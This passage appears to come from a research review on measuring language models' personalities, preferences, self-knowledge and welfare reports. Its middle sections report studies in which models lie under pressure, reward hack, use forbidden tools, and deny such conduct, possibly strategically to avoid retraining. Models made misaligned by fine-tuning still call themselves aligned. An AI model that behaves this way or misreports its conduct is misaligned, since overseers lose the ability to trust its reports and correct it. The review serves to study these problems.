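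The models may have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, though the drop in quality when outcomes were harmful suggests that they did not ignore the consequences. Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the drop may reflect that training rather than a general ranking of outcomes. The study also left out the most advanced models because of their cost.

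The fitted utilities therefore predict well how a model will choose between described outcomes, but not what will make it work harder. They may still predict other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

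## Personality questionnaires

In a personality questionnaire, a model rates descriptions of itself rather than choosing between options, as it does in a preference test. Most studies use the Big Five, which describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

### How a model takes the test

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by Juan Manuel Contreras, uses a typical procedure. Besides the questionnaire designed for language models, Contreras gave the 25 models the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Each item completes the sentence "I see myself as someone who ..." with a phrase such as "is depressed, blue", and the model replies with a number from 1 to 5. Contreras put every item in a fresh conversation and repeated it 30 times at temperature 1.

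Sixteen of the 44 items are reverse-worded, so agreement indicates less of the trait. The researcher subtracts those answers from 6, so a 5 becomes a 1, and then averages the items for each trait. Thirty repeats were enough to estimate the averages precisely. For seven models whose token probabilities are available, the scores correlated at 0.999 with scores calculated directly from the probabilities.

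Studies report three kinds of reliability. The first is agreement among items, usually measured by Cronbach's alpha. Across the 25 models, alpha was between 0.63 and 0.80 for every Big Five trait except extraversion.

Scores on the questionnaire designed for language models correlated very highly across repeats, partly because each score was the mean of 15 runs. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single run would have a reliability of about 0.65 to 0.92, close to the usual range for people.

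The third is stability across wordings or formats. Contreras also wrote scenarios in which the model picked one of four replies to a realistic request. The statements and scenarios covered the same 12 tendencies, but the models' rankings on the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. This is a harder test than paraphrasing, because choosing a reply may not measure the same thing as rating a description.

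### Reverse-worded items

People filling in questionnaires tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a bias called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10 percent for the size of this effect in people. A model with the same bias can look consistent when it is not. If it answers 4 on a five-point scale to both "is outgoing, sociable" and "tends to be quiet", the identical answers conflict, because reverse scoring turns the second 4 into a 2.

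Suppose many models answer eight items about extraversion, and each item's scores have a variance of 1, with 0.1 from real differences in extraversion, 0.3 from differences in how readily the models agree, and 0.6 from independent error. If agreement indicates extraversion on all eight items, Cronbach's alpha is 0.84. If four of the items are reverse-worded, the tendency to agree raises four scores and lowers the other four, so it cancels out of the total, and alpha falls to 0.33.

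Repeating the questionnaire would not reveal acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items, because it recurs in every run, as a judge's position bias does. With no reverse-worded items, total scores from two runs would also correlate at 0.84, even though three quarters of the stable variance would come from acquiescence.

Extraversion showed this pattern in Contreras's data, with an alpha of 0.93 for the forward-worded items alone but 0.17 for the full scale. The averages for the two kinds of item differed by 0.64 points, which Contreras attributes to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. Acquiescence that was equally strong in every model could not have lowered alpha, so either the models differed in how readily they agreed, or being outgoing and being quiet are not opposites in models' self-descriptions as they are in people's.

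Contreras used only the forward-worded extraversion items in later analyses, which restores a high alpha but removes the check on acquiescence. The boldness and verbosity scales of the new questionnaire also have few reverse-worded items, so acquiescence may have inflated their alphas of 0.93 and 0.94. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) makes a broader claim, stated in its title.

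### One respondent or a population?

Contreras treats each of 25 models as one respondent. Other researchers study a single model, or have one model play many respondents. The reliability figures from these three designs measure different things.

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had sixty people complete Chinese versions of the Big Five Inventory-2 and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, along with reworded versions of both, twice, two weeks apart. The participants' scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.72 to 0.93. Four models completed the same questionnaires 100 times each. The researchers reported the variance of each model's scores instead of a correlation, and concluded that models are much less stable than people.

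The two statistics do not support that conclusion, because the variance measures absolute reliability and the correlation measures relative reliability. GPT-4o's extraversion scores, on a scale from 12 to 60, had a variance of 5.1, and the human correlation for extraversion was 0.889. If the people's scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, that correlation would imply an error variance of 8² × (1 − 0.889), or 7.1, which is larger than GPT-4o's.

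A closer comparison treats the four models as four respondents and calculates ICCs from their average scores and the variance between runs.

| Trait | Retest correlation, 60 people | ICC, four models |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Openness | 0.86 | 0.87 |

By this calculation, the models were about as reliable as the people. But four models are far too few for a precise estimate, and most of the variance between them arises because GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored very high on agreeableness and conscientiousness, while the two small models scored near the middle of the scale.

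In the population approach, one model plays many respondents. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models simulate fictional characters and real people, then measured how consistently they ranked relative to one another on personal values after conversations about different topics. Every model's simulated respondents were less stable than human ones. A high stability coefficient in such a study would show that a model keeps its characters distinct, not that the model itself has a stable personality.

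In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained two small open models to answer as people with specified Big Five profiles. They drew 500 profiles and gave each the same questionnaire twice, so that only the random choice of answers differed. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.63 for a questionnaire with four items per trait and 0.69 for one with five.

Milano and Marocco decline to call agreement between repeated model runs test-retest reliability. When people retake a test, their scores also reflect the occasion and any real change in them, whereas the model's scores vary only because of sampling noise. Contreras describes agreement between runs as equivalent to test-retest reliability because new conversations share no memory.

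The choice of term affects comparisons with people. Milano and Marocco's correlations resemble published human values for short questionnaires, but they depend on the temperature. As the temperature approached 0, the model would give the same answers every time for a given profile, and the correlation would approach 1 even though the questionnaire had not improved. Wang and colleagues' comparison has a related weakness, because the people waited two weeks between tests and the models did not.

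### Changes of prompt and model size

Some early studies found models' personality scores fairly stable. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes near-human stability in GPT-3.5 and Alpaca-7B, and better reliability in larger versions of Google's Flan-PaLM. It also describes a much broader test by Huang and colleagues (2023), which used 2,500 combinations of instructions, items, languages, option labels and option orders.

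In their PERSIST study, Tosato and colleagues gave open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which measures manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Larger models answered more consistently, but even in those with more than 400 billion parameters, answers on the five-point scale had standard deviations above 0.3 across 250 question orders at temperature 0. Paraphrasing the items increased the variation further in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters but had no clear effect in smaller ones.

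Two plausible ways of making the answers more consistent failed. Tosato and colleagues rewrote items that assume a human life, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers varied about as much as before. Having the models reason before answering generally made the answers vary more, although most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen models became more confident in each answer. The models gave different reasons from run to run, which led them to different ratings.

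A trait score can be reliable even if responses to a single item have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are independent, averaging eight items reduces that to about 0.11. If the models' true trait scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the reliability is then 0.96. The PERSIST results are therefore compatible with the high correlations between runs on Contreras's questionnaire. Averaging helps less if a particular question order shifts all of a trait's items in the same direction, which can happen when earlier answers influence later ones.

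Rewording a questionnaire can also shift a model's average score by much more than repeating it does. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's conscientiousness score averaged 55.1 on the ordinary questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 1.2 between runs, but 48.7 when the model had to complete each statement with a word from "never" to "always". The two versions are not strictly equivalent, because a person may strongly agree that they are tidy without claiming to always be tidy. Missing answers caused some of the other differences. ChatGLM3-6B often refused to answer items in two of the reworded versions, which lowered its scores.

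### Predicting behaviour from self-reports

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology. One task measured risk-taking by how many cards a model turned over in a gambling game. Another measured sycophancy by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after reading a user's contrary opinion.

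Self-reports were more stable in instruction-trained models than in versions without that training, with about 40 percent less variability on the Big Five. They still predicted behaviour poorly. Only about 24 percent of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but hardly affected their sycophancy.

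Low reliability could explain part of this result. Han and colleagues looked for associations within each model, across runs that differed in temperature, system prompt and random sampling. A single model's self-reports vary little across such runs, and much of that variation is noise, so many real associations would be too weak to detect.

However, noise does not explain the directions of the associations. Chance accounts for roughly a fifth of the significant ones. If the rest were weakened versions of the human associations, about 90 percent of the significant associations should have had the same direction as in humans.

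Contreras compared models with one another, so there was more real variation for self-reports to reflect. The 25 models produced 2,500 replies to everyday requests. Three model judges rated all the replies and 151 people rated a sample of 300, both using the same five traits as the questionnaire.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judges' ratings | Human and judges' ratings |
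|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Models' self-reports of guardedness, meaning how cautious they are and how readily they refuse, correlated at −0.14 with human ratings. Low reliability cannot account for this result. The self-reports had a reliability of 0.975 and the human ratings 0.62, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.78 by the attenuation formula. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

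For verbosity, by contrast, the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for unreliability raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.71. But with 25 models, the 95 percent interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also had almost no relation to how many words the models wrote (0.12).

Checking a questionnaire against model judges alone can be misleading. The responsiveness scale would seem valid from its correlation of 0.53 with model judges' ratings, but it hardly correlated with people's ratings of the same models. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for testing several traits.

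### Questions about a specific behaviour

A correlation may also be weak because the questionnaire is too general. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above about 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while stated intentions reach about 0.47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which cover one behaviour in one setting. For example, the model might be asked whether it is cautious, and also whether it intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

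Eleven models answered the questions and then did four tasks. When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on three of the tasks. The best Big Five trait for each of these tasks had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Across all four tasks, 3 of 88 Big Five correlations were significant at the 5 percent level, fewer than expected by chance.

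Some of the advantage may have come from putting the questions and the task in the same conversation. The specific questions came in opposite versions, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had been asked about. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations.

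They also measured how well self-reports and behaviour in the shared conversation matched those in the separate ones. Treated as rough reliabilities, these figures give the largest correlation, positive or negative, that one could expect.

| Task | Correlation, shared conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behaviour | Largest expected correlation |
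|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

The correlation for honesty in separate conversations was close to the highest one could expect. Inconsistent self-reports and behaviour could explain much of the weakness in the correlation for risk-taking.

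The models described their sycophancy fairly consistently, but their behaviour changed once the questions were no longer in view. The unreliable measure can therefore be the behavioural one rather than the questionnaire. A model's sycophancy might still be stable across separate conversations, but these figures do not measure that.

In the implicit bias test, models sorted words associated with different social groups. Models with stronger self-reported intentions to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. The self-reports therefore predicted behaviour well, but in the opposite direction to their literal meaning.

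The correlations behind these averages also differed greatly between models. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Assigning the models personas made their self-reports more consistent between conversations in three quarters of cases, but it did not produce a link with behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost or lacked one.

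## Self-reports about conduct and alignment

Developers can test a model in only a small share of the situations it will face after release, and tests of long tasks with tools and several people are expensive to build. Asking the model whether it would deceive a user, resist correction or cause harm is much cheaper. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) gives this as a reason developers may turn to a model's own account of what it would do. Researchers can check such an account by putting the model in the situation many times and counting how often it behaves as it said it would, but they have no agreed check of this kind for reports about feelings.

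### Consistency and truth

Suppose a model lies in 30 percent of tests that pressure it to lie, and a researcher asks it several times how often it would lie under that pressure.

| Report | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and true | 30% every time | 30% |
| Inconsistent but true on average | Between 10% and 50% | 30% |
| Consistent and false | 0% every time | 0% |
| Inconsistent and false | Between 0% and 20% | 10% |

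Repeating the question cannot correct a false report, and a model that always answers 0 percent looks as reliable as one that always answers 30 percent.

A model can give the same false denial every time for several reasons. Training may have taught it to call itself honest without making it honest. It may be misreporting strategically, for example to avoid being retrained, in which case its best strategy would be to keep the denial the same. Or it may have no information about its own conduct and repeat what people generally write about AI assistants.

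### Nine tests of self-prediction

Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models from six labs, and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. Six of their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, general knowledge, sycophancy, reward hacking (here, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points), lying under pressure and the use of forbidden tools. In two others, the model worked as an airline's customer service agent and could break the airline's rules or transfer the customer to a human. The last gave the model opportunities to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die.

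Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, a condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user insists on another. Blandfort and Pawar had the model predict its rate in each condition, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. The correlation should be high if the model can predict where it gives in more often, and a model that makes the same prediction for every condition scores zero.

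| Basis of the prediction | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| **From a description of the situation** | |
| Model states its own rate | +0.04 |
| Model says how often it would put one value above another | +0.09 |
| Model states the rate of AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Model picks which of two situations makes the act more likely | +0.22 |
| **With more information** | |
| Own rate, given its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
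| Own rate, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| Rate of AI agents in general, given the exact questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | +0.35 |
| **Without asking any model** | |
| Average measured rate of the other models | +0.53 |

Direct self-reports did badly partly because many were denials that barely varied. Llama 3.3 70B answered 0 percent for every subject when asked how often it would give in to a user. The paired comparison did better because a model that has to name the riskier of two situations cannot give the same denial for both.

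Unstable answers do not explain the weak correlations. The predictions had a split-half reliability (the agreement between two halves of the answers) of 0.8 to 0.95, probably in part because the models answered at temperature 0. Even a reliability of 0.8 lowers a correlation by only about a tenth, according to the attenuation formula.

### Descriptions of AI assistants in general

More information improved the predictions, but when models saw the exact questions, they predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Their predictions about themselves also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as their own (+0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers mostly describe AI assistants in general, probably based on what the models learned from text about AI.

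If all models behaved alike, a general description would also be a good self-description, and the result would mean little. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation between conditions was specific to each model. The share was about 4 percent for general knowledge and 10 percent for reward hacking, but about 97 percent for breaking the airline's rules. Self-knowledge could have helped a great deal there, yet self-reports had a correlation of +0.01, or +0.11 when the models could see the test material. However, this evaluation had only seven test conditions, and the models saw only the start of each conversation, so they may have failed to predict how a long exchange would go rather than their own tendencies.

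On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, models put their own rate 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general. Asking about AI agents in general instead of "you" reduced the average understatement across all nine evaluations from 19 points to 7, but it did not make the estimates more accurate. The average size of the error was 27 points, compared with 25 when the question was about "you". When asked about agents in general, models overestimated some behaviours, above all reward hacking.

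Denials became firmer when the question sounded more incriminating. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for reward hacking fell from 75 percent to 0 when the question spelled out that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points. This looks more like learned or strategic denial than ignorance. But Blandfort and Pawar also used a technique that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions, letting models say how many acts on a list they would commit without saying which. The answers still did not track behaviour. The researchers say their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

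The leading models in the study (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) did not give detectably better self-reports than the smaller ones, although the interval for the difference (−0.12 to +0.17) does not rule out a modest advantage. Four models trained on records of their own behaviour learned to predict it in narrow cases. The training also changed their behaviour, so their self-reports partly described how they had behaved before training.

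### Why a constant answer carries little information

In the evaluation with forbidden tools, every model predicted that it would never use one. This prediction was correct in every test scenario for GPT-5.5 and for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning. The other models used a forbidden tool in about 42 percent of scenarios on average. Both groups made the prediction equally consistently, so it could not be used to tell which models would avoid forbidden tools.

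Bayes' rule shows how little such a denial is worth. Suppose 10 percent of models would deceive a user in some situation. All the honest models deny it, and so do 98 percent of the deceptive ones. After a denial, the probability that a model is deceptive is

0.1 × 0.98 / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.098

which is almost the same as before. If each model always gives the same answer, a hundred more denials leave the figure at 9.8 percent. An admission would be far more informative, because in this example only deceptive models make one.

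A constant answer can also look accurate. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. A model whose answer changes in only 5 percent of cases can score 95 percent by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best constant prediction, so this model's skill would be zero.

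In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the correct answer, 623, to an arithmetic problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models had wrongly predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

### Emergent misalignment and self-assessment

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow material makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the original case, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and it went on to suggest violence as a way to make quick money and to advocate eradicating humanity. Such models are useful for testing self-reports because researchers know the models' conduct has changed and can check whether their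 self-descriptions change too.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. They then tried to realign the same models by training them on correct answers or secure code. They measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts, counting the worst of ten replies to each. The models also assessed themselves by choosing between two labels, giving a number, rating their agreement, and answering an unrelated question in one of two languages that stood for the labels. All scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1.

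| Training material | Harmfulness after bad data | Self-assessment after bad data | Harmfulness after good data | Self-assessment after good data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models had a harmfulness score of 0.07. Across all 15 models, harmfulness and self-assessment had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can get informative signals about a model's safety by asking the model itself.

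The correlation mainly shows that self-assessments distinguish the stages of training. If both measures ranked the three original models lowest, the six retrained ones in the middle and the six misaligned ones highest, but were unrelated within each group, the expected correlation would still be 0.87.

The correlation also does not reflect a gap between the trivia models' measured harmfulness and their self-assessments. Retraining lowered the largest model's harmfulness to 0.18, so the two smaller models must have averaged about 0.55, not far below their earlier 0.67. These two models' self-assessments can have averaged at most 0.21. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the self-assessments suggested that the smaller models had recovered when they mostly had not.

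Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper separation. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then asked it in 150 trials whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Prompts with a harmful reply in ten runs |
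|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |

The models trained on code, legal and security data called themselves aligned every time, but they were not. Weckauff and colleagues call this pattern an inverted persona. They saw a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B.

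### Comparing the two designs

The two studies used different models, and only Vaugrante and colleagues followed theirs through retraining. Weckauff and colleagues tried more kinds of training data and also had models choose between two descriptions. The results are closer on the four self-assessment formats that both studies used. Even the Qwen models that always chose the aligned description gave themselves scores of 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code averaged 0.36, which is within that range.

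Much of the apparent conflict may come from the forced choice. A model that considers itself somewhat misaligned but still closer to the aligned description will choose that description every time.

When Weckauff and colleagues showed the insecure-code model one of its own replies next to an alternative, it picked its own 97 percent of the time when that reply was harmless but only 14 percent of the time when it was harmful. Guessing in this forced choice would have given 50 percent, so the model systematically picked the alternative over its own harmful replies. The model trained on security advice was the most harmful of the six, yet its self-assessment was no higher than 0.41.

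Both studies also overstate how harmful the models' typical replies are, because they count the worst of ten. A model that gives a harmful reply 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of giving at least one across ten attempts. Weckauff and colleagues found lower rates of harm in single runs for every model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares eight harmful behaviours and finds that models with nearly the same overall rate can differ greatly in which ones they show, so a single rating of "misaligned" does little to predict what a model will do.

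The studies support using self-assessment as a warning but not as reassurance. A clear rise in self-reported misalignment after fine-tuning is a good reason to test a model's behaviour. A model that calls itself aligned may still behave badly, either because its training data changed its conduct more than its self-description or because only its self-description has recovered.

Even a true admission does not show that a model can observe itself. Weckauff and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmful advice may teach a model to play a malicious character, which would then describe itself as malicious without any access to the model's internal states. A model's self-reports can still affect other models trained on them. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on self-reports written by a misaligned version of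 itself, while self-reports from the original model had no similar effect.

### Can a self-description reproduce a model's choices?

*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) tests whether a language model can write a description of itself that makes another model choose as it does. The title refers to quines, which are programs that print their own code. Ten models answered 110 two-option questions, such as whether a headline should use a memorable rounded figure or the exact one. Each model then wrote descriptions of itself, and Babu and colleagues put these in other models' prompts and asked those models the same questions.

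They measured similarity with a fidelity score. If the author chooses the first option of a question with probability p and the other model does so with probability q, then

fidelity = 1 − [H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2]

averaged over the questions, where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures how uncertain a choice is. Identical probabilities give 1, and certain but opposite choices give 0. If the author always picks the same option and the other model is split 50–50, fidelity is 0.69.

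Two runs of the same model had an average fidelity of 0.979, compared with about 0.89 for different models before reading anything. The choices were therefore highly repeatable, but the researchers had selected questions on which answers rarely changed when the options were reordered.

| Text given to the other model | Average change in fidelity |
|---|---|
| Author's self-description, about 100 words | −0.014 |
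| Author's self-description, about 500 words | −0.018 |
| Author's self-description, about 2,000 words | −0.013 |
| List of the author's answers to the same questions | +0.097 |
| Preferences that the researchers had assigned to the author | +0.198 |
| Author's self-description while following those assigned preferences | +0.185 |

Whatever their length, the self-descriptions did not bring other models' choices any closer to the author's. The last row shows that models can follow a self-description when it contains the relevant information. That comparison is not entirely fair, because an author with assigned preferences had them written out in its prompt. The assigned preferences also differed more from the other models' usual choices, which left more room for improvement.

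An honest account of a model's values might never mention headlines, so Babu and colleagues do not treat a failed reconstruction as proof that a description is inaccurate. But the descriptions did not preserve even the choices of the model that wrote them. When a fresh copy of that model read its self-description, its average fidelity fell from 0.979 to 0.918, a slightly larger drop than when it read unrelated prose of the same nominal length.

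### Does a model know which model it is?

A model able to identify its own name and version could at least draw on what others had published about it. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally tells them. They identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or version. A correct answer in an ordinary chat window may therefore come from the system prompt.

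The models also estimated their abilities poorly. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance. These estimates hardly changed when the models could search the web and test themselves by writing code. When the models did revise them, it was mostly because they had worked out when their training data ended and inferred that they must be a later model. Variengien calls these quick results, and suggests that models' ideas about themselves may come more from text about earlier models than from their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar explain generic self-reports in much the same way.

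Evidence on whether models recognise their own writing is divided. According to Blandfort and Pawar, *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that ten models rarely did better than chance. Its models also tended to attribute high-quality text to GPT or Claude. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a chat-trained model could very accurately distinguish its own text from that of people and other models, given only a sentence or two. This result is compatible with Variengien's, because a model can recognise a familiar style without knowing its own name.

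Outsiders can identify a model from its answers even if the model cannot name itself. *Forty Questions* (2026) used prompts such as "Name a color" and compared the one-word replies with earlier answers from 94 models. Forty replies identified the right model 92.5 percent of the time, because each model tends to repeat its unusual answers. An auditor who wants to know which model a company is running can therefore learn more from its replies to such prompts than from asking it directly.

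## Self-reports about feelings and welfare

Researchers have no agreed way to check independently whether a language model feels anything, so those who study its reports of contentment or distress have to rely more on consistency than those who study its reports about its behavior. If a model gives the same answer each time, that can seem like a reason to believe the answer.

### From consistency to credibility

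Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, argue that if several independent measures of a model's welfare agree across many conditions, the most plausible explanation is that they all measure the same thing. Welfare here means what is good for a being for its own sake. The inference from steady reports to true ones has four premises:

1. The model gives the same report when researchers repeat or reword the question, and its behaviour fits the report.
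2. Chance does not explain this agreement, so something stable in the model produces it.
3. That stable thing is the state the report describes.
4. The state is a feeling, or matters to the model's welfare in some other way.

Consistency experiments support only the first two. The third requires the model to detect its own state, understand the question and answer accurately, and Tagliabue and Dung list all of these as assumptions. They also leave open whether models have welfare, and ask how to measure it if they do.

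Rival explanations of the report cast doubt on the third and fourth premises. As with denials of misconduct, the report may be a memorised script or a wording learned in training. It may also reflect a real internal state that is not a feeling, such as a running estimate of how friendly the conversation is.

| Source of the report | If the question is reworded | After a friendly or hostile conversation | If researchers alter the internal state |
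|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised script | Same report, if the model recognises the question | Same report | Report does not follow |
| Trained wording | Same report, if training covered such variants | Same report | Report does not follow |
| State that is not a feeling | Same report | Report varies | Report follows |
| Feeling | Same report | Report varies | Report follows |

The table leaves out exact repeats because the model runs almost the same computation each time, so all four explanations predict similar answers. Resistance to leading questions doesn't do much to separate the explanations either, since a developer can train a model to keep to an approved answer under pressure. The last two rows are identical, so none of these tests can distinguish a feeling from another state that responds to the same things.

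Too much consistency can even count against a report. Suppose a script and a feeling are equally likely explanations when a model says it is content, and it says so equally after praise and after insults. If a script would produce this pattern 95 percent of the time and a feeling only 40 percent, the probability of a feeling falls from 50 percent to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.95) = 30%

This reasoning applies to moods. A lasting trait, such as a sense of purpose, should not change with one conversation.

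### Stated interests and chosen letters

Tagliabue and Dung compared the stated preferences of three Anthropic models with the models' choices of what to read. They first asked each model three open questions 100 times and had another model extract keywords from the replies. For Claude Sonnet 4, "consciousness" came up 80 times when they asked what it would most like to talk about if it could select anything, 79 times when they offered it complete freedom, but only 25 times when they invited it to talk about any topic it liked. With that last wording, Claude Opus 4's most common keyword was "liminal", and consciousness was not in its top ten, although it was a leading topic with the other two.

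The models then explored a virtual environment of four rooms, each with 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. The rooms changed places between sessions, and each model had ten sessions per condition. In two conditions, once the model had read four letters, entering a room either cost or earned coins. The room of stated interests cost ten times as much as the room of criticism in one of these conditions and paid a tenth as much in the other.

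The table gives the average share of letters that came from the room of stated interests. Reading equally from all four rooms would give 25 percent.

| Model | No coins | Stated interests cost most | Stated interests pay least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When the letters earned no coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 favoured those that matched their stated interests, but Sonnet 3.7 did not. Single sessions were unreliable, since Sonnet 4's share for matching letters ranged from 31 to 77 percent. When critical letters earned the most coins, Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 of them and 2.5 on its stated interests, while Sonnet 3.7 read 5.8 and 2.3. Only Opus 4 still read slightly more letters on its stated interests (3.6) than critical ones (3.3).

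Tagliabue and Dung conclude that preference satisfaction can in principle serve as a measurable stand-in for welfare in some current systems. Two models' choices matched their self-reports, but the match may not depend on the content of those reports. Letters about consciousness differ from coding problems and insults in many ways, and a model might choose them even if its self-report had named other topics. Giving each model the letters written for another would test this. The two measures are also not fully independent, because the models made their choices by writing text too. A learned habit of writing about consciousness could produce both the stated interest and the choice.

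The coin results are hard to interpret because the models had no use for the coins. Opus 4 had at least 128 of its 200 coins left in all eight sessions with a recorded final balance, so it never had to give anything up to read what it liked. The models earned rewards for entering a room rather than for reading, and Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the room of criticism, accumulating an average of 1,150 coins. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge both problems but argue that the content still mattered, since the models reacted differently to the same coins. In one session, Opus 4 stopped visiting rooms and wrote that it needed to resist the temptation to accumulate coins.

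### A wellbeing scale with small changes to the prompt

In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung used the Ryff scale, a 42-item questionnaire about autonomy, personal growth, purpose in life and three other aspects of wellbeing. They adapted items that assumed a human life and put each item in a fresh conversation. Most of the models they tried usually refused to answer, so they kept the three Claude models and added Hermes 3.1 70B, an open model. These four models are therefore not a typical sample.

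Each model completed the scale 20 times per condition at temperature 0.7. Three of the five changes affected only the format of the reply: putting it in a code block, ending each sentence with a mathematical symbol, or adding a flower emoji after every word. In another, the model first rated a fictional dialogue for publication, and in the last, it was told to dislike cats. Total scores can range from 42 to 294, with higher scores meaning greater reported wellbeing.

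| Model | Original (SD) | Code block | Symbols | Flowers | Dialogue | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3.1 70B | 161 (9) | 165 | 173 | 183 | 167 | 155 |
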